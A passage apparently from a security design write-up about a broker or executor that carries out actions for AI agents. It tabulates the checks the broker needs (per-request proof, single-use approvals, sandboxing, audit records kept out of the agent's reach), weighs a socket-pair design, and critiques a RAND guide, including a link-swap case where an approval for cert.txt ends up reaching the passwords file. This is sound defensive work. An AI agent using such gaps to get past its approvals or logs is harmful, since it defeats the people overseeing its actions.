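| The executor has the agent's own proof of the request | There is no separate runtime, or the executor can trust the runtime to speak for every agent | No |
| The caller has permission for this action on this object | The only caller may do everything the executor can do | Yes |
| The policy applies to the actual object, and the executor confirms the object at use | Requests carry open file descriptors instead of names, or only the executor can change what the names refer to | No |
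| An approval fits one caller, one request and one object, and works once | No action needs approval | No |
| A sandbox limits the programs that a request starts | The executor starts no programs | No |
| A reply comes from the right program and answers this request | It returns on the same protected connection, which carries one request at a time | Partly, through mutual TLS |
| A record exists before the action, out of the agent's reach | Nobody will need to investigate later | Partly, through audit logs |

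Commey's broker could perhaps use a private socket pair for each cell, which would make several of these checks unnecessary. A cell can contact only the broker, so it could not pass its end of the socket pair to anything else. The broker could then drop the signature and the nonce log, which take up most of the 4 milliseconds. The launcher would have to reconnect every cell whenever the broker restarted.

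RAND covers who is communicating and whether anyone can read or alter the message in transit. Much of the page lists product names, so it is useful for choosing products, but it is too general for designing a protocol. Despite its title, the page doesn't explain which parts of a message to sign. It recommends "Auth0 2.0" for exchanging credentials, presumably meaning OAuth 2.0, since Auth0 is a company. Hodgson and colleagues say the guide isn't a substitute for expert advice, which a protocol designer would need. A system could follow every recommendation on the page and still accept the approval for `cert.txt` after the link was changed to point to the passwords.
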